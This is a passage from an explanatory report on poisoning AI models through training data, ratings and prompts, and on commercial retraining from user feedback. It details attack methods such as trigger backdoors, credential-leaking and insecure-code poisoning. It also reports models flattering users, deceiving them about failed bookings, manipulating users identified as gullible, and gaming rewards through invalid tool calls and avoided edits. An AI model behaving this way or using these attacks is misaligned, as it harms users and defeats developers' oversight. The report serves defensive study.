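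An insider can do harm even if every stored example is clean. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) gave the attacker control only over which stored examples the model replays. Their attack favours classes on which the model's recorded error is high, which leaves less practice for the others. It keeps the mix of classes close enough to normal to pass an automatic check. On CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images, the attack reduced final accuracy from 50.4% to 29.3% for the basic replay method, and from 65.2% to 34.2% for the method that had been most accurate. Someone who only submits data cannot carry out this attack, but a developer who checks the stored examples should also check the software that selects them.

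### Harm from a single task

Most of these attackers need access to the model, to the data for several tasks, or to the developer's own systems. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with almost none of this access in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2026. Their attacker supplies the data for one task, never sees the model, and knows nothing about the tasks before or after it. The model keeps no examples from earlier tasks.

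Such an attacker cannot calculate gradients, so the researchers used ordinary image corruptions such as blur, noise and low contrast, and left the labels correct. The "base" attack blurred every picture in the task. The "bait" attack blurred only the pictures from half of the task's classes, which lets the model tell the classes apart by sharpness instead of by what the pictures show.

The researchers split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and blurred one class in the third task. The table gives final accuracy, in per cent, on clean pictures from the other four tasks.

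| How the model trained | Earlier tasks, no attack | Earlier tasks, bait attack | Later tasks, no attack | Later tasks, bait attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 93.4 | 93.8 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| One task at a time, with LwF | 62.3 | 43.8 | 63.9 | 50.2 |
| One task at a time, with 2,000 stored pictures | 73.9 | 73.8 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

When the model trained on all the tasks together, the blur harmed only the task that contained it, because clean pictures of the other classes in the training set preserved what the model knew about them. Under LwF, the model trained for a while on only the poisoned task, so its weights adapted to that task without clean old pictures to correct them. The old model's answers to the new pictures, which LwF uses as reminders, may also have become less useful because half of those pictures were blurred.

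The model also did worse on later tasks because it started learning them from the damaged weights. After one bait attack, it almost never chose the class whose training pictures had been blurred, and it chose the paired class with sharp pictures far too often. The researchers found these errors slightly distorted the boundaries between classes learned afterwards. They suspected the false shortcut caused this, because blurring the whole task did little harm to later learning. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) has since described attacks that poison one update specifically to keep the model from properly learning the next.

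On CIFAR-100, with the whole fourth task blurred, overall accuracy under LwF fell from 48.8% to 39.1%. Accuracy under EWC fell only one point, but it started at just 33.9%. Mixing five kinds of corruption lowered accuracy less than blur alone did.

When the researchers made LwF's protection ten times stronger, the bait attack's damage to later tasks on CIFAR-100 fell from 12.6 points to 7.4. Its damage to earlier tasks rose from 3.1 points to 7.1, because the model had retained more old knowledge that it could lose.

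The attacker must corrupt nearly all the pictures in the affected classes. On CIFAR-100, blurring every picture in half of a task's classes, or 5% of all the training data, worked well. Blurring only 80% of those pictures, or 4% of all the data, had much less effect. This attacker is more like a company that supplies a whole batch of training data than like one user among thousands.

The 2,000 stored pictures in the table prevented the harm to other tasks, but they were all clean when the attack began. Pawlak and colleagues acknowledged that a real developer could not count on this.

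### Detecting a poisoned task

Checking accuracy on the new task would not reliably reveal the attack, because developers normally set aside part of each new batch for testing, and here that part is corrupted too. Accuracy on the corrupted test pictures looked reasonable, although accuracy on clean pictures was much lower.

Pawlak and colleagues instead looked at how much a task had changed the model. They named their test after "task vectors", which record the difference between a model's weights before and after training. The procedure itself compares activations, the signals that pass through the network's layers. It runs the task's pictures through the old and new versions of the model and finds the difference in average activation, dₗ, at each layer l. It then adds these up from the first layer onwards:

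Sₗ = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₗ

The developer plots the totals against the layer number and draws a line from the first total to the last. The line is steeper when training has changed the model more. To set a limit, the developer trains on one early task, assumed to be clean, several times from different random starts and takes the steepest angle. If the angle for a later task exceeds this limit, the developer discards that task and restores the saved weights.

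With this limit, the test caught 80% of the base attacks and 60% of the bait attacks, and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean tasks. These percentages match a trial of 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, so the false-alarm rate represents a single task. At these rates, the developer of a service where one task in 100 was poisoned would discard nearly four clean tasks for every bait attack caught. An unusual but honest task might also change the model enough to be flagged, and an attacker who knew about the test could try milder corruptions. The researchers found that the mildest did little harm, so the test might at least limit the damage.

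### Do these results apply to language models?

The attacks that cause forgetting are probably much less effective on mixed user data. A chatbot's training batch contains many subjects at once, so it is more like the first row of the table than the second. The danger would be greater if a developer trained separately on a narrow batch, such as conversations in a rare language, and a few people had written most of it.

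*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested whether backdoors survive several rounds of further training in two families of openly available language models, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3. In earlier work, simple backdoors had faded, much as they did in image classifiers. The new attack chose its trigger so that the gradients of the poisoned examples lined up with those of ordinary tasks, which made later clean training less likely to erase the backdoor. More than 99% of the backdoor's effect survived. The attack requires access to a model's gradients, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have, though an attacker might try using the gradients of a similar open model.

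Researchers have also studied backdoors that a model's supplier plants before release. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracks them through two stages of clean training, first on examples of successful work and then on rewards for completing tasks. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) tests defences against backdoors that stay inactive until a customer trains the model further on harmless data, so a safety test before that training would miss them. In both cases, the attacker has far more control than a user who can only type messages and rate answers.

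Planted false facts need no trigger to appear in a model's answers. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued a language model's general training on text containing deliberate errors. One model that saw only poisoned text came to give helium's atomic number as 4 (it is 2) and explained that the nucleus has four protons. With more of the same training, its writing broke down into repetition, but the false answer remained. The poisoning continued throughout that run, so the run is weak evidence about how long a false fact would last once honest users' data began to correct it.

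## 2023 to 2026: poisoning language models through prompts and ratings

Users of a commercial chatbot can write prompts and rate the replies, but they cannot read its weights or choose its training schedule, so they cannot carry out most of the attacks on replay and regularisation. Since 2023, researchers have tested how much damage attackers can do with prompts and ratings, first studying paid raters and then ordinary users.

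### A paid rater who plants a trigger

Many developers preference-tune their chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attacker who is one of the paid raters. The attacker writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to each, and marks the more harmful of the two replies as better. If the attack works, anyone who knows the word can add it to a request to get past the chatbot's refusals. The harmful requests don't look suspicious, because developers collect such requests to train the model to refuse them.

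The researchers simulated the attack on a public set of about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Without an attack, the smaller reward model scored the safer reply higher about 73% of the time, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) lowered that figure to 42.5% on prompts with the trigger. On ordinary prompts it was still about 74%, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

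Corrupting the chatbot took about ten times as much poisoned data. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when the poisoning rate reached 5%, or about 2,100 comparisons, which Rando and Tramèr thought might be impractical. In the second stage, the attacker can neither write nor label the replies and must rely on the corrupted reward model. The researchers also suspected that RLHF tolerates some dishonest ratings because it already has to handle disagreement among honest raters. An attack on a single topic, murder, worked at 3% but had only a limited effect on other topics.

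These results assume that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages and does not check for hostile ratings. Rando and Tramèr warned that checking could become harder if developers automatically used feedback from millions of untrusted users.

### Ratings alone and prompts alone

The attacker in *RLHFPoison*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, has less control, and only chooses which of people's rankings of existing replies to reverse. A rater who handles other people's prompts is in much the same position and cannot insert an unusual trigger word.

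In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied an attack by a user who writes prompts but never rates or edits replies. The attacker uses prompts that lead a chatbot to write toxic replies that the reward model wrongly scores as harmless. If these prompts all mention the same person, training rewards the chatbot for toxic replies to prompts that mention that person. The researchers developed the prompts using a small public language model and a public toxicity classifier, so the attacker did not need access to the real chatbot's weights or its reward model.

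They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot on 4,000 prompts, 1% of them poisoned, and estimated that two to ten users could supply the poisoned ones. They then tested it on 700 toxic comments from Wikipedia and scored its replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. In the strongest result, the replies averaged 0.254 when the prompt contained the trigger, a politician's name, and 0.078 when it did not. The original chatbot scored 0.074 with the trigger and 0.079 without it.

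Poisoning more of the prompts did not make the attack stronger. Toxicity with the trigger was 0.179 when 5% of the prompts were poisoned, 0.232 at 20% and 0.217 at 50%. This irregular pattern suggests that results vary a lot between training runs, and the 1% figure may be partly due to luck. In a model with 2.7 billion weights, the crafted prompts raised toxicity with the trigger to 0.346, compared with 0.166 for randomly chosen prompts containing the name. In a model with 125 million weights, the random prompts raised toxicity about as much as the crafted ones (0.302 and 0.298).

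Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a more accurate reward model would weaken the attack, and that stronger chatbots might refuse many of the prompts. They suggested that developers check high-scoring replies with several reward models before training on them, since an attacker would then have to find prompts that worked against all of them.

### Why the attacker wants a reply the model gives half the time

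Users of many chatbots can both write prompts and rate the replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) examines what a single user can do by combining the two. In one example, the attacker wants the model to describe an invented African animal called a "wag" as real.

A model will rarely claim that wags exist unless prompted to, so the attacker would have almost nothing to approve. The attacker therefore puts a true statement and a false one in the prompt and has the model pick one at random, then approves the reply if the model picks the false statement and disapproves if it picks the true one. The model generates the reply, as the service requires, but uses wording the attacker supplied.

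The attack works best when the model gives the false reply about half the time. Hillel and colleagues explain this in terms of the training gradient, and a simple case with only two possible replies makes it concrete. Let p be the probability of the false reply and s the model's preference for it over the true one, measured so that

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Training on an approved reply increases the logarithm of its probability. The slope of log p with respect to s is 1 − p, so one approval pushes s upwards by an amount proportional to 1 − p. But the attacker gets to approve the false reply only when the model gives it, which happens with probability p. The expected push per attempt is therefore proportional to

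p(1 − p)

| Probability of the false reply | Push from one approval | Expected push per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

If the false reply is very rare, the attacker rarely gets to approve it. If the model nearly always gives it, approval changes very little. Disapproving of the true reply has the same expected effect, so doing both doubles the total, which still peaks when the model gives the false reply 50% of the time.

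An attacker can still use a rare reply by trying many times. When the model gives the reply 1% of the time, a single approval pushes the model toward it almost twice as hard as at 50%, but the attacker needs 100 attempts on average to see the reply once. A limit on requests would stop this, but a limit on ratings per account would not, because most of the attempts need no rating.

The formula also suggests why ratings alone are a poor way to introduce a new claim. The model almost never makes the claim when people ask ordinary questions, so p is close to zero. A similar effect may have protected the chatbots in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, because a chatbot that nearly always refuses harmful requests produces few harmful replies for even a corrupted reward model to reward.

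In practice, models came close enough to an even split. Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion weights, gave the false reply 47% of the time, and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time. Zephyr, the 7-billion-weight model used for the main experiments, gave it 68% of the time, which still produces 87% of the largest possible expected push. Hillel and colleagues tested only the prompting on GPT-5 and did not retrain it on the ratings.

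As training makes the false reply more common, further approvals from the same prompt have less effect. An attacker could test each new checkpoint and adjust the prompt so that the model again gives the false reply closer to half the time. The experiments trained each model on a fixed set of data, so they did not test this strategy.

### Choosing a false answer and volunteering one

For the wag experiment, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them from the attacker and the rest from a public collection. They used KTO, a form of preference tuning that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a forced-choice test, the trained model chose between a true statement and a false one. In an open-ended test, it answered a question such as "What is a wag?", and GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the planted claim.

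On forced-choice questions, Zephyr chose the false statement about wags 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. The figure rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the plain question. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

The researchers also planted false financial news, such as a claim that the S&P 500 share index had dropped 9% in a day. The model chose the false news 34% of the time with no poisoned examples in its training data, and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones.

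The forced-choice test closely resembles the attack, though. In training, the attacker rewarded the model for picking the false statement from two in the prompt, and the test also presented two statements. A model could learn to choose the false statement without mentioning it when asked a plain question.

This mostly happened in the open-ended test, where the model went back to the kind of answer it had given before the attack, both for wags and for the false news. It did so with training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples in which 10% to 40% were poisoned, so even 2,000 poisoned examples were not enough. In a preliminary experiment with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the planted claim appeared in 16% of answers. An attacker would need an enormous number of accounts, or very little feedback from honest users, to supply half of a large service's feedback.

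This failure came from the difficulty of getting the model to carry a false answer over from a contrived prompt to a plain question, not from a shortage of poisoned data. When the researchers let the attacker write training replies directly, 200 examples out of 2,000 were enough to make the model give the false answer to 93% of open-ended questions. Preventing users from writing the replies therefore gave considerable protection against invented facts.

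It gave much less protection against insecure code. The attacker approved of programs that didn't check whether a website's security certificate was genuine, a flaw that would let an eavesdropper intercept the data. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, the model wrote this flaw into 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests. Hillel and colleagues suggested that it is easier to make an existing behaviour more common than to override what the model already knows. Skipping the check is a familiar shortcut, so the ratings only had to make the model use it more often. A coding assistant may therefore be a more promising target than a chatbot that answers factual questions.

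The training method also mattered. When the researchers repeated the wag attack with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies in which one is marked as better, the figures were only 11% in the forced-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. The paper describes these effects as comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%. DPO does not make the attack impossible, but this result suggests that the attack's success depends on more than the user's control of prompts and ratings.

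### Why honest data may not dilute the poison

Adding more honest data lowers the poisoning rate but doesn't necessarily weaken a backdoor, which is an association between a trigger and the attacker's chosen behaviour. Honest users don't type the trigger, so their data contain almost no information about how the model should respond to it. People who doubt that feedback poisoning is practical often point out that one user's data are a tiny part of the total. That argument is stronger for a running average, where honest points pull directly against the attacker's, than for a backdoor.

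The main evidence for this comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models from scratch on general text (pretraining), mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random. Each poisoned document contained normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The attacker's goal was to make the finished model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

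The models had from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger ones trained on more clean text, and the largest had more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250 at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when it saw a trigger. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the training set included 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether it contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is less than 0.1% of the largest set. They found the same pattern with a backdoor that made an 8-billion-weight Llama model comply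 with harmful requests.

The number of poisoned examples needed still depended on how the model was trained. For the German backdoor, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch also made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggested that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. If so, an attacker might do better to spread poisoned examples over many batches than to send them all at once.

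Rando and Tramèr had earlier concluded that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. In their experiments, two passes through data with 3% poison worked, but less well than one pass with 5%, even though the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. But repeating a prompt may add less than using a new one, and the 5% data contained about 850 more distinct poisoned prompts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rate from that of the number of distinct prompts. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data directly, which makes their evidence on this question stronger.

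The experiment with false news was consistent with these results. Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success in the forced-choice test depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They suggested that most honest ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract the attacker's. That explanation would be less convincing for a topic that many honest users ask about and rate carefully.

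### From poisoned documents to poisoned ratings

Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents applies to pretraining, where the attacker writes both the trigger and the response the model should learn, so it does not estimate how many ratings an attacker needs. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the gibberish in each one was a complete example of the behaviour. A thumbs up contains far less information. The wag experiments, which reached 93% when the attacker wrote the replies and failed almost completely when the model wrote them, suggest how much this can matter.

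Training a reward model on users' ratings also makes the attack harder, because it has to survive both stages of RLHF. Rando and Tramèr found that this took roughly ten times as much poison. Some services may train more directly on ratings, as Hillel and colleagues did, and would lack this protection.

Later training can also remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues placed all the poison at the beginning of the Llama model's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 further clean examples reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the rate below 30%. These examples targeted the specific behaviour the attacker had planted, but a real developer might not know what to correct. If a service kept learning from its users, an attacker could also keep sending poison. The attacker would then need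 a fixed number of examples to plant the backdoor and more to maintain it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that training on clean data does not always remove a backdoor. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a program whenever it came across a certain kind of file path. After all the clean training, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, so the later stages did not weaken the backdoor.

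The poison in that experiment was about 100 million tokens, around 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5% instead of 92.7%. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, which gives about as much poison as the 250 documents, the largest model still ran the command occasionally. A small amount of poison can therefore still affect a model after clean training, but the experiment does not support the idea that 250 documents would reliably give an attacker control of a finished agent.

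### Other behaviours and larger models

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model to leak a user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half of the training set, and success became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data did not predict whether the backdoor would work, which agrees with Souly and colleagues. However, the number needed was much higher than for making a model switch to German.

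The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor showed the backdoor behaviour on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. The models had learned from the clean examples when not to use the behaviour. Adding clean data may therefore help hide a backdoor while leaving it just as easy to plant.

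Complicated triggers also require more poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers that worked only when several strings of text appeared together. With ten strings, most training runs failed to learn the backdoor accurately from 10,000 examples. An attacker who makes a trigger very specific to avoid accidental activation may therefore have to send far more data.

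The evidence on model size is mixed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% for a model with 600 million weights to 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested backdoors in models with up to 70 billion weights and found no steady trend. A backdoor that made models misclassify text worked well at 70 billion weights. Another, which changed the sentiment of their answers, worked at 8 and 12 billion weights but failed at 7 billion and failed completely at 70 billion, so model family or training settings may matter as much as size.

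These later studies do not settle whether ordinary users could mislead a much larger chatbot with prompts and ratings. In the experiments by Rando and Tramèr, Chen and colleagues, and Hillel and colleagues, the largest model trained had 13 billion weights, and the attack through an ordinary user's thumbs-up button was tested only on models with 7 billion.

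## From 2025: commercial models retrained on live use

Since 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each described training models on the reactions of ordinary users. None reported a deliberate attack, but their accounts help in judging the risk because they show how much such feedback can change a working product and how the companies found out when it changed for the worse.

### OpenAI withdraws an update to GPT-4o

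OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

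According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains the model on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

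A small change in the weight of one signal can be enough to reverse a model's preference. Suppose the main signal favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 1 point, and users' ratings favour the flattering reply by 3. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply wins when

3w > 1 − w

which is true once w exceeds 0.25. A developer who keeps w low therefore limits what any group of raters can do, honest or not.

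No attacker was involved in the GPT-4o case. A few hostile accounts would probably have struggled to produce the same effect, because flattery appeals to a large share of honest raters. So the episode is good evidence that ratings can shift a chatbot's general manner, but it is little help in estimating how many dishonest ratings would plant a narrow behaviour.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Their reaction was weak evidence, because the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just been trained to get good ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update because of the users' reactions.

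### Learning which users to mislead

Training on feedback from simulated users has produced much worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on ratings from other language models playing users. After each round of conversations, they used the best-rated and worst-rated ones as good and bad examples for KTO, the preference-tuning method that Hillel and colleagues used in their attack. The updated model then held the next round.

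The simulated users rewarded responses that would harm a real person. Some wanted encouragement to go back to drugs. Others asked the chatbot to book a ticket and could not see that the booking system had failed, so they tended to give a bad rating only if the chatbot admitted the failure. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was recommending heroin to a nervous chef and reporting bookings it had never made.

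At first, every simulated user gave ratings of this kind. The researchers then cut the share to 2% in the conversations about personal problems, and gave the model notes on each user, like those in a chatbot's memory. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to treat everyone else normally. In one comparison, a man confessed that he kept shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised his honesty and offered to help find the causes of his stress. When they described him as gullible, it told him his wife needed to be more submissive.

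Ratings from the other 98% of users could not correct this, because they did not affect how the model treated people with a different description. Williams and colleagues compared the result to a backdoor that forms without an attacker, with the user's traits as the trigger. Adding honest data fails to weaken an ordinary backdoor for the same reason.

Williams and colleagues list deliberate poisoning as one reason real feedback might reward harm, but they did not simulate an attacker. If hostile users had a recognisable profile, the damage would presumably fall mainly on people who shared it, so an attacker would have to resemble the people they wanted to harm.

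Two defences worked poorly. The researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on tests for flattery and toxicity. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk people out of booking, which also avoided admitting an error.

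The researchers used a small model and chose situations where they expected trouble, so the experiment cannot show how common such behaviour would be in a real chatbot. But the result makes a low share of bad feedback look less reassuring when the model can tell who is giving it.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first used live training for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor reported that releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

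In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a similar update cycle for Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and releases the new checkpoint if it passes the tests, which include CursorBench, its own set of programming tasks. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a new version several times a day. This schedule depends on users reacting quickly, and most respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Each batch contains billions of tokens because the signal from these reactions is noisy.

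Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The model's edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they could add up for a company that can repeat the process every few hours.

The training also taught Composer to exploit flaws in the reward. Composer reads files and runs commands through "tool calls", and Cursor originally discarded any example in which a call was invalid. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

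The other flaw was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could not be penalized for code it didn't write. It started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is sometimes right, but nothing in the reward kept it from becoming more frequent, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward.

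### Do real users expose cheating?

Cursor justifies training on live use by arguing that simulations cannot reproduce the user. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and object when the model fails them. Jackson and colleagues therefore regard each attempt to exploit the reward as a bug report. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, also said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and then try tricks that they do not use in production.

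This is a good argument when faults are accidental, but the clarifying questions are a weak example of it. Cursor found that problem by watching the editing rate and does not credit users' complaints in the post.

The argument is much weaker for users who want the model to go wrong. It assumes that people keep code that works for them and reject code that doesn't, but an attacker would keep the bad code. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss malicious users, and their post describes no limit on how much one account can contribute and no test for planted behaviour. Cursor may have such protections without publishing them.

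Feedback from honest users would not necessarily correct the model, either. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, poisoned ratings taught a model to write code that skips the check on a website's security certificate. Code with that flaw usually runs, so an honest programmer who missed the flaw would also keep the code and wouldn't send a dissatisfied message. A reward for edits that users keep could then reinforce the flaw through honest users' behaviour as well as the attacker's.

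Each batch should still be large enough to protect Composer's general behaviour from a few accounts, and rare triggers are the more plausible danger. Frequent retraining both helps and hinders an attacker. A new checkpoint every five hours would give a dynamic attacker several chances a day to see what had worked, whereas a model retrained once a year would give almost none. But Cursor trains each checkpoint mostly on data that the same checkpoint generated, so old poison soon leaves the training data. An attacker would have to keep supplying more, although the old poison's effect on the weights could last.

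Cursor is also considering versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. If a version were trained on data from fewer people, each person would contribute a larger share of that data.

Cursor has used data from its users to train Grok 4.5 as well as Composer. It trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, using trillions of tokens of this data. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed its editor Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

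### "Love" reactions as a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's test of a simpler signal, the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. The researchers chose this "Love" reaction partly because people who used it more were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive it, then trained a Llama 3 chatbot with 70 billion weights on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and Love.

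They compared versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts per version. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart. Training therefore taught the chatbot to say goodbye, and at the highest weight it sometimes did so repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Safety scores also fell somewhat in both versions trained on Love. The 28% gain in the reaction rate was small in absolute terms, from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%.

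This low rate makes it easier for an attacker to influence training. Suppose an attacker's accounts send 0.01% of all messages but give a heart to every reply. Honest users give a heart to about 0.1% of replies, so the attacker would supply roughly 9% of all hearts. Meta adjusted its training set so that 10% of the examples were replies with hearts, which would give the attacker control of about 0.9% of the examples, some 90 times their share of messages. Capping reactions from each account would reduce this influence, though an attacker could get round the cap with Sybil accounts.

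Han and colleagues knew that some feedback was adversarial. Users tend not to reward refusals, even correct ones, so the reward model learned to give valid refusals lower scores. Removing such examples with a small safety classifier helped only slightly. The researchers did no major filtering and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the adversarial examples. That reward might restrain a push towards openly harmful replies, but it would do little against a false claim or an insecure line of code that its training had not covered. The Love model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

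### Learning from what users write back

A heart reaction conveys little, so another group at Meta tried to use the text of users' replies. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. They classified 26.5% of user messages as second attempts at a request that included some feedback on the first answer, and only 1.25% as praise.

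In the first method, a Llama model with 8 billion weights rewrites its earlier answer in response to the user's objection. Preference tuning then trains the model to produce answers more like the rewrite than the original. The second method uses a short description of each user's preferences, drawn from past conversations. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model picks the best and the worst for that user.

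Ten people preferred the trained models to the original 72.6% of the time for the first method and 74.0% of the time for the second. Filtering accounted for most of the gain from rewrites. The researchers dropped any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. In a test where an AI judge compared answers to real requests, training on rewrites raised the model's success rate by 23.4 percentage points with the filters and by 2.5 points without them.

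These filters remove unhelpful feedback, but Jin and colleagues did not test them against poisoning. A false correction can produce a fluent, well-organised answer, which a reward model may score above the original. Rewriting also gives an attacker more control over the training text than a thumbs up does. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, attackers with full control of that text did far better.

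The second method gives users less to manipulate because the reward model, not the user, chooses between the answers. It raised the model's success rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions, from 20.9% to 77.9%. A version that ignored who the user was reached 77.0%, so nearly all the improvement on that test came from a reward model that the developer controlled. Information about the user made more difference to personalisation.

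Jin and colleagues also compared two training sets of equal size for the rewriting method, one from 1,268 users and the other from 10. The set from more users produced the better model. A developer who limits each person's contribution for security may therefore also improve quality. The study used a fixed collection of old conversations, and the researchers expected larger gains from a model that kept learning while in use.

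### Whose data the companies use in late 2026

Many assistants now adapt to people without retraining. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (November 2026) reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback. The same companies also collect conversations to train later models.

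OpenAI sets out its current terms in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* and, for businesses, *Is my data used for model training?*, and Cursor in *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. All three treat individuals and organisations differently.

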